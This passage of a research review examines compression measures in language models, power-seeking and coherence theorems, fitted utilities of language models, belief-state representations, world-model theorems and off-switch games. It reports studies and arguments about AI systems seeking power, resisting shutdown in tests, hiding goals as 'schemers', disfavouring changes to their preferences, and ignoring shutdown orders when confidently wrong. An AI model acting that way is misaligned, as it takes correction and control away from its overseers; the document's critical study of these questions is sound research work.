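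The basic fault remains. A language model adds no noise to its layers, so the exact vector almost certainly identifies the token the model has just read. If so, the true I(X;Z) is constant here too, and the curve changes only because of the soft bins. Conklin and colleagues claim only that their estimate is useful for comparing models on the same data, not that it recovers the true entropy. Read that way, their result describes how a model groups its vectors by direction, which is similar to what Goldfeld and colleagues concluded about the older curves.

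Complexity could also fall without the model forgetting anything. Early in training, the vectors for "bank" might all point the same way. Later they might point in one direction after "river" and another after "savings". The current token then accounts for less of the variation between vectors, so the estimate of I(X;Z) falls even though the model has learned to distinguish more. Conklin and colleagues find that in better models, a smaller share of the information is about the current token and a larger share is about the words before it. The estimate also falls when X covers three or four tokens, but the models were reading up to 512, so context from before those few tokens could have the same effect.

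For a related reason, the optimum may not be a strict limit. The proof that expressivity can't exceed complexity assumes that a layer gets information about the following text only through X. In a language model, the layer also draws on earlier text that X leaves out, so a model could exceed the limit even if the measurements are accurate.

### Does compression cause good performance?

Conklin and colleagues then examined 47 open models from six families, using each model's average score on six benchmarks that cover mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. The rank correlation with this score was −0.38 for complexity, 0.08 for expressivity, and 0.52 for the ratio of expressivity to complexity, their measure of optimal compression.

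Conklin and colleagues found the strongest correlation, 0.76, with a different quantity, which they call preference information. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected, and estimated how much information a model's vectors contain about which answer people preferred. This is an imperfect measure of alignment. They point out that the preferred answers in the dataset were often simply more relevant or more correct. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should also do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was only 0.39 on the one benchmark that tests instruction-following. A model can also represent what people prefer without acting on it.

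Neither correlation shows causation, because one hidden difference between networks can produce a fairly strong correlation, as it can with the measures of generalization. Newer models tend to have better data, longer training and more careful post-training (the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions), and each of these could raise both the benchmark scores and the information measures. Post-training did raise preference information in Meta's Llama models. Conklin and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, but models from the same family share much else, so the 47 models are not independent tests.

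Prediction loss is an obvious baseline, since running a model on ordinary text to estimate its compression also yields its loss on that text. Conklin and colleagues show that the two are related during training, but they don't test whether compression predicts benchmark scores better than loss does. They suggest using their measure to choose checkpoints or decide when to stop training, and leave both for future work.

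Testing whether compression helps requires changing how much a network compresses. Engineers can do this by adding the bottleneck objective to the training loss and noise to the layers. The noise also makes the mutual information well defined. Alemi and colleagues took this approach in 2016, and *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* reports that their classifier outperformed ones trained with several standard methods of preventing overfitting on MNIST and was harder to fool with deliberately altered images. This is good evidence that a compression penalty can be useful, but it doesn't show that networks compress without one.

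*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes a similar intervention for language models, with experiments that include GPT-2. Its training algorithm alternates between phases that favour prediction and phases that reduce the entropy of the model's internal representations. The design was based on the observation that these two goals repeatedly moved in and out of conflict during ordinary training. These many short cycles differ from the single long compression phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, and the paper's entropy measure differs from the one Conklin and colleagues used.

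## Agent theory: do trained systems seek power and act on a utility function?

The frameworks so far describe how a network learns and what its parts store, while agent theory is about what a capable system will choose to do. Two of its claims have shaped much of the thinking about AI risk. One is that capable agents with almost any goal will try to gain power and avoid shutdown. The other is that capable agents will act as if they were maximizing a utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it.

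### Counting reward functions

The power-seeking claim rests on the idea that some things, such as money, help with most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a theorem about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent takes actions to move between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

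Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills it and the game ends. If it goes right, it can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
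|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, whatever the particular numbers are. If a reward function makes the ghost the best outcome, swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's or the apple's produces two reward functions that make going right best. In the theorem, "most" means most of the ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states.

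Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state, V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from that state on, and the average is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

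Shutdown is usually a state with no exits, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid it under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but didn't prove it.

Trained networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and follows an optimal policy. A language model sees only its input, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. The count also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although engineers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues recognize this too, but warn that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

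### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to outcome A can be matched with n settings of its own that lead to B, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. For example, if a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A for 1 and B for the rest, five times as many settings lead to B. Even a procedure that picks a final state at random satisfies the definition, so the tendency doesn't depend on the agent having goals.

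Turner and Tadepalli applied this argument to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player starts in a room with a key and can find a sword elsewhere. If keys earn more than swords, an agent can do well without leaving the room. Swapping the two rewards gives it a reason to leave, but only if its training algorithm explores well enough to find the sword. DQN, an older algorithm, never gets out of the first room whatever the rewards, so changing them can't retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable and therefore more prone to power-seeking. This would explain why weak agents show no such tendency, but the claim rests on an argument about the game, not on an experiment with trained agents.

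*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines whether the result still holds for trained agents. It assumes that the agent learns a goal and that this goal fits the rewards it received in training. Usually, several goals fit the same rewards. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

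Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Any goal that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could visit again and again. The new goal fits the training data just as well, because neither state occurred in training. If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on, which is 90% when n is nine.

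The proof requires that the agent give enough weight to the future, that it be in a situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and that no reward be negative. If every state had a negative reward, shutting down could be the agent's best option. The most doubtful assumption is that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with its training.

In Wang and Murfet's parenthesis experiment, the choice between rules was strongly biased. With one set of added strings, all 100 models learned the counting rule, although the nesting rule fitted the data equally well. A biased choice could make shutdown avoidance more or less likely than the theorem implies, and the count doesn't show which.

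### Turner's later view

Turner later rejected using such counts to predict what training will produce. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) mainly criticizes the argument that training will probably produce "schemers", AI systems that hide their real goals, because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. Turner writes of being "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them, and regrets spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking theorems.

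The essay repeats the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong. Someone who counted functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, but it learned to add.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments count parameter settings. Turner replied that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do that. Counting parameter settings is closer to the approach behind the learning coefficient and the bound that did best in Zhang and Louis's audit, but nobody has used either to make an estimate for a goal such as avoiding shutdown.

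Turner also argues that a network trained with modern reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal, even if it often behaves in ways that earn reward. During training, the reward determines how strongly each example changes the network's parameters. The theorems about optimal policies describe an agent that does maximize the reward function, so they may not describe the systems that training produces. Turner still takes other risks seriously, including people building agents out of language models and giving them large-scale projects.

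### How many states is shutdown?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the count depends on how the environment is described. Its example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", an inescapable network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions make entering it optimal.

The same thing happens in the Pac-Man example if the screen after death can be any of ten colours and each colour counts as a separate state. Ten of the twelve outcomes then lie to the left, so dying is best for 83% of the rearrangements instead of 33%. Accepting this result would mean that we could make agents safe just by adding colours. We could object that no sensible agent cares about the colour, but that relies on knowledge of what agents care about, which the count was supposed to make unnecessary. The count therefore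 fails something like the reparametrization test from the first section.

Thorstad also points out that "power" in the theorem only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals. An agent that wants to save the whales would seek power too. A person may find money useful for nearly everything and still not rob a bank, because other values rule it out. To conclude that AI systems would disempower humanity, one has to show that they lack such values or give them too little weight.

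Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad treats this as evidence about language models in general. It shows that GPT-4o can recognize the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do during a long task.

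*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives more support to the idea that power is useful for most goals, but finds limits on what that idea can predict. In many situations, no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options. The prediction becomes more informative when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Those cases matter most but are also the hardest to test, much as Soares feared.

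### Why consistent preferences might matter

The argument for utility functions starts from the fact that an agent with circular preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice, and juice to coffee, and will pay a dollar to trade up to a drink it prefers. If it starts with coffee, it will pay to exchange the coffee for juice, the juice for tea, and the tea for coffee. It then has the same drink and three dollars less. A trader can repeat this until the agent's money runs out.

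An agent can avoid this trap if its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. If its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent, then a finite list of outcomes can be ranked and assigned utilities U, with U(x) > U(y) whenever the agent prefers x to y. An expected-utility maximizer also ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities, so an even chance of outcomes with utilities 10 and 0 has expected utility 5. An agent's choices fit this rule only if its preferences between gambles satisfy further conditions. For example, if it prefers x to y, adding the same chance of z to both must not reverse the preference.

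According to coherence arguments, capable agents will come to have utility functions because agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a series of trades. But such an agent loses money only if someone offers it the right trades, and it could remember the earlier ones and refuse the last. Incomplete preferences needn't lead to exploitation either, and some researchers propose using them to design agents that accept shutdown.

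The claim can also become impossible to falsify. If an "outcome" can be a whole history, the agent in the example may enjoy trading drinks, and its behaviour maximizes a utility function after all. Researchers can test the theory only if they fix the list of outcomes in advance.

### Fitting utilities to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a fixed list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

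They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as the language models got larger, even on comparisons held back from the fitting. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with the drinks, compared with 25% if choices were random. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utilities of the possible results.

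A consistent ranking could still come from something simpler than wanting the outcomes, such as how pleasant each sentence sounds. Mazeika and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on this. In the first, larger models valued intermediate situations according to the results they would probably lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. In the second, models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

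The study also found that outcomes giving an AI non-coercive power tended to have higher utility, but this tendency didn't grow with capability. With some exceptions, more capable models assigned low utility to outcomes involving coercive power. They also assigned lower utility than less capable models did to future changes in their strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

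### How much depends on the question?

These questions require a model to answer "A" or "B", even if it has no preference or would otherwise decline to rank human lives. Averaging the answers over both orders of the options removes any bias towards one letter, but it also hides inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" contradicts itself when the options are swapped, yet the average makes it appear indifferent between the outcomes.

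In the study's best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But when asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's. The researchers interpret the calculated values as hidden preferences. Another interpretation is that the model has no settled view and its answers depend on how the question is asked.

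The calculation can also magnify small differences. It fits the utility of N lives in each country with a curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

and finds the numbers of lives at which two curves are equal. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. When Δb is 0.23 and a is 1, the rate is about 1.26. If the model pays little attention to the number of lives and a is only 0.1, the same difference produces a rate of about 10. A slight preference for one country's name could therefore look like a shocking moral judgment.

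The finding that larger models rank outcomes more consistently within one format still holds. However, the third check is passed only in a narrow sense, because a utility function should also predict choices when the wording changes and when the model acts instead of answering a question.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as one would expect from a system pursuing the wrong goal. They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

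error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The error is the squared bias plus the variance, and "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 and 14 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, so its error-incoherence is 10%. One that answers 7 and 13 has no bias and a variance of 9, so its error-incoherence is 100%.

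The tests covered science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was also true when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise only because harder questions require more reasoning. Long reasoning might still be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause.

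Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a toy experiment, transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

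Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence reflects only the size of variance relative to bias, not how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" but rarely makes mistakes, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at pursuing goals. The tasks also had well-specified objectives, so the study gives little evidence about models trained towards the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate in such models as they improve.

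These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Their utility model treats variation between answers as noise around a mean, so a language model can have stable average preferences and still act unpredictably on any one occasion. A stable average is not enough for coherence arguments, because an agent can lose money through a series of individual choices.

### Behaviour in shutdown tests

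Language models have resisted shutdown in some tests. This is evidence of a risk whatever the cause, but it isn't yet evidence for the power-seeking theorems. A model may resist because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, because it is imitating stories about AI, or because it misunderstood which instruction takes priority. None of these explanations involves the number of outcomes that shutdown would rule out, which is the basis of the theorems.

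One attempt is also weak evidence about whether a model has a stable goal. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about its own disconnection, it responded differently almost every time. Researchers need many attempts with varied wording before they can call a response a tendency.

A direct test of the theorem would vary the number of outcomes. Experimenters could train many small agents on the same task from different random starting weights, then offer each a choice between shutdown and a new area with n places to stay. If training picks a compatible goal at random, at least half the agents should avoid shutdown when n is 1, and at least 90% when n is 9. Splitting the shutdown state into ten harmless variants would test Thorstad's objection in the same experiment. The papers by Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramar contain proofs and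 worked examples but no such measurements, so they leave the second and third checks open.

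## Agent theory: do trained systems hold beliefs and world models?

An expected-utility maximizer needs probabilities as well as utilities. Two lines of theory specify which probabilities a capable system must represent. Computational mechanics, which grew out of research on predicting chaotic systems, describes what a good predictor must track. A pair of theorems from Google DeepMind describes what an agent must contain if it can adapt to many changes or reach many goals.

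### Belief states

A hidden Markov process has an internal state that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. One such process, Mess3, has three states and the symbols A, B and C. State 1 emits A 77% of the time, state 2 favours B and state 3 favours C.

The observer's belief state η is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the symbols so far. (The term doesn't imply that a network believes anything.) For each symbol x there is a matrix T^(x). Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the observer computes

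η_new = ηT^(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT^(x))

For the symbol A in Mess3, the matrix is

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

An observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After an A, the entry for state 1 is a third of the first column's sum, or 0.283, and the other two are 0.025 each. Dividing all three by their total gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B comes next, the same rule gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

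Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty in one of the three possibilities. Each sequence of symbols gives one such point, and for Mess3 the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

### A fractal inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next symbol would carry this pattern in its activations, the numbers its layers produce for a given input. They trained a network with four layers and 64 activations per position on sequences from Mess3. The network never saw the hidden states. They then used linear regression to find the formula

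b ≈ Wa + c

that best turns the activations a into the correct belief state b. When they plotted its output for the last layer, the fractal appeared.

A regression with 64 inputs might fit well by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the formula on 20% of the data, and it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they paired activations with the belief states of other inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. They also looked at checkpoints from early in training, instead of a separate untrained network, and found that the fractal emerged only gradually, so the architecture and random starting weights don't explain it.

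Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however, because the belief state is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and the same holds for the other symbols and states. The network has to compute something close to the next-symbol probabilities anyway, so finding the fractal can't show that it tracks anything more.

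Shai and colleagues' second process does separate belief states from next-bit probabilities. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. A good predictor still has to distinguish these states, because they give different probabilities for later bits. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the network's representations with distances between the true belief states, and found an R² of 0.95. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) For distances between next-bit probabilities, the R² was only 0.31.

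In this case they found the pattern only by combining the activations of all the layers. This is consistent with the theory, since the last layer needs only enough information to predict the next bit, but the prediction is easier to satisfy because it doesn't specify a layer. The theory also doesn't strictly require the representation to be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the linear representation found after training is an empirical result.

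### From toy processes towards language

The belief states of a realistic process would need far more dimensions than a network has, so a language model could hold them only in compressed form. Nobody can write down the hidden process behind English, so researchers also have no correct belief states to compare the model's with. Most therefore still choose the process themselves, as *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) does for data from interacting agents.

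Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, kept artificial processes but used ordinary language models. They gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. The models received no extra training. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear regression on the best layer's activations recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

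The effect is real but smaller than an R² of 0.99 suggests. Balcells and colleagues also used sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. In most of their main examples, regression on the resulting activations still recovered the full process's belief states surprisingly well. Sequences from the full process usually gave better results, and in two of the four families of processes the activations revealed more about the belief state than the true next-letter probabilities could. The team had also selected processes that the models predict well.

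*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real language. While a 2-billion-parameter model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. At each word or piece of a word, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Knowing this rule, Jerpelea could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the current direction.

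The activations of a 110-million-parameter model trained from scratch on this text encoded those beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. But a control model, trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognizing traces of the eight directions, and only a small part from having learned how one direction follows another. As the theory predicts, the two models did equally well before the first switch, when having learned this gives no advantage.

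The evidence from ordinary text is limited. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, and found 13 candidates. If such a shape encodes a belief state, a point's position in it should predict the next word better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed at least one of two versions of this test, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. This difference could be due to chance, because all three random groups would fail about 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as the candidates.

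Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards particular corners and checked whether the text changed to match. The random groups scored about as well as most of the candidates. Only one candidate did well on both tests. Its corners seemed to stand for the third, first and second person, but an automated judge couldn't reliably recognize the second-person corner even in unaltered text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

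### Readable information may go unused

A regression can show that activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. The work on mutual information showed that a layer's exact state almost always identifies the input, so anything one could calculate from the input could also be calculated from the activations. Requiring a linear formula rules out most accidental cases but not all, because the network may represent something else from which the belief state happens to follow. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their network updates its beliefs by the Bayesian rule.

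To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and observe the output. Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state at the last ten positions of a prompt with a different one. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's prediction moved to what the new belief state implied. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect. The representation, or something closely tied to it, therefore influences the prediction.

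But a belief state includes the next-letter probabilities, and these alone could account for the change. So Balcells and colleagues also altered belief states in ways that leave those probabilities untouched. Later layers carried the alteration forward, but the team couldn't establish that it affects predictions further on. Nobody has yet shown that a language model uses the part of a belief state that goes beyond next-letter prediction.

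A network trained on the board game Othello gives clearer evidence that a network uses what it represents. It learned to predict legal moves, and researchers found a representation of the board in its activations. Richens and Everitt (2024) recount in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that changing the represented board changed the predicted moves to match, even for boards unlike any in training.

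### A causal model from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes good decisions after its environment changes, when it knows what has changed. They prove that the agent's choices under enough different changes determine a causal model of the environment, meaning which variables affect which others and how strongly.

An invented example shows how to extract the model. A medical AI decides whether to prescribe a painkiller, which is worth 4 points to a patient with disease Y and costs 1 point for a patient without it. We want to know the probability p that a patient has Y after doctors have cured everyone of disease X. We tell the AI that a fraction q of the patients have been cured of X only, and the rest of both diseases. Prescribing is then worth

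q(4p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 5pq − 1

points on average, so a good agent starts to prescribe when q passes 1/(5p). If it switches at q = 0.25, p is 0.8. We then repeat the questions for patients who have all been given X. If the payoffs are the same but the switch comes at 0.4, p is now 0.5, so X must affect Y.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, and with every mixture of such changes. Its decision can't affect the environment, which excludes most of what people mean by an agent, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to those cases. The best decision must depend on the environment, and whoever extracts the model must know the payoffs. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the extracted probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the extracted model can omit weak causal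 links.

In the accompanying experiment, Richens and Everitt simulated agents in 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Each agent chose at random whenever the two decisions differed in value by less than a set limit. With the limit at 30% of the usual difference, the method still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A world model from an agent's goals

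*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the environment. It defines a world model as a table of transition probabilities, which give the chance that each action leads from one state to another. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and that the agent sees the current state completely. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of subgoals and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Unlike the coherence arguments, the theorem assumes competence rather than consistent preferences.

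The extraction works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time, and the agent must press it ten times. The agent wins if it first turns left and the door then opens at most k times, or if it first turns right and the door then opens more than k times. Its first move shows which bet it has taken. When k is 2, turning right wins 62% of the time, but when k is 3, turning left wins 65% of the time. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left at k = 3, and the estimate of the door's chance of opening is (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. With 100 presses, it switches at k = 30, and the estimate is 0.295.

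For N presses and a true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for p = 0.3.

| Agent's success compared with the best possible | 10 presses | 100 presses | 1,000 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.145 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.458 | 0.145 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences, but the model can be inaccurate about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit on the model's error for a perfect agent with 100 presses is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent needn't distinguish a rare disaster from an impossible one.

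Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the next step needn't contain a world model. It has to choose the best action, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that action is to work.

The experiment tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For sequences of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' experience grew. The method worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents were planners built around an explicit model of the environment, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test whether a network trained without such a model develops one.

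### A shape and an existence proof

Shai and colleagues predicted how belief states would appear in a network's activations by calculating an intricate shape from the data-generating process alone. The activations could easily have failed to match it. The world-model theorems can't fail a test in this way, because their conclusion follows for any agent that meets the assumptions, and they don't apply to other agents.

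The theorem also doesn't specify where the model is or what form it takes. It applies even to an agent that is only a giant table listing the right first move for every possible goal. Someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the table, but no part of the agent represents them. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the information exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. The objection to linear regression applies more strongly to their result, because they don't look inside the agent at all.

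Because the method works from behaviour, an auditor could use it on a model whose weights are secret. Richens and colleagues hope that extracted world models will help people check whether an agent's plans are safe. But even their small environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome to ask about, and nobody can list the states of the real world. The agent also has to answer each question as competently as it would act, and an AI system that recognizes a test might not do so.

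Another obstacle is the theorem's requirement that the agent see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this requirement. So far, researchers have used the result mainly as an argument. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as a reason to train language models to simulate agents' environments.

Neither theory predicts how a system will behave in situations it hasn't met. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that computational mechanics doesn't predict whether a network will generalize to sequences held out of training. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers new situations, but it can only be used to infer what an agent knows from its success in them. A developer would first have to establish that the agent copes with those situations, which is what the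 developer wanted to find out.

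## Agent theory as a training method: assistance games and shutdown

Some agent theories prescribe how to train an agent, while the theories of power-seeking, utility and world models describe agents that already exist. Researchers can test a prescribed method by training an agent with it. Two such methods address the worry that an agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown. Assistance games make the agent uncertain about its goal, while a newer proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley trains it to have no preference about when it is shut down.

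### The off-switch result

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game of this kind to study when a machine would leave its off switch enabled. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

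Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice, but doesn't know whether she would like it. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, and not booking is worth 0. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth

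0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

Asking is better because Alice refuses only the bookings that would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that asking is better than either acting without permission or not acting at all, provided the person chooses rationally and the machine thinks the action could be good or bad.

The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear the answer. If this happens with probability e, asking is worth 18 − 26e in the first case and 40.5 − 41e in the second. The unsure assistant should ask unless it mishears more than 31% of answers, but the confident one should ask only if it mishears less than 1.2%.

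### Confident and wrong

Confidence does little harm if the machine is right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a machine made confident by a programming error. It can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on something only the person knows. In 10% of cases, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty machine is still uncertain, as the theory recommends, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Either value is better than taking the safe action or shutting down, so the machine ignores whatever the person says, including an order to shut down.

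Uncertainty protects people only from mistakes to which the machine assigns some probability. Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown command solves the problem in Carey's simplest game, but fails if the machine can avoid situations where the command works.

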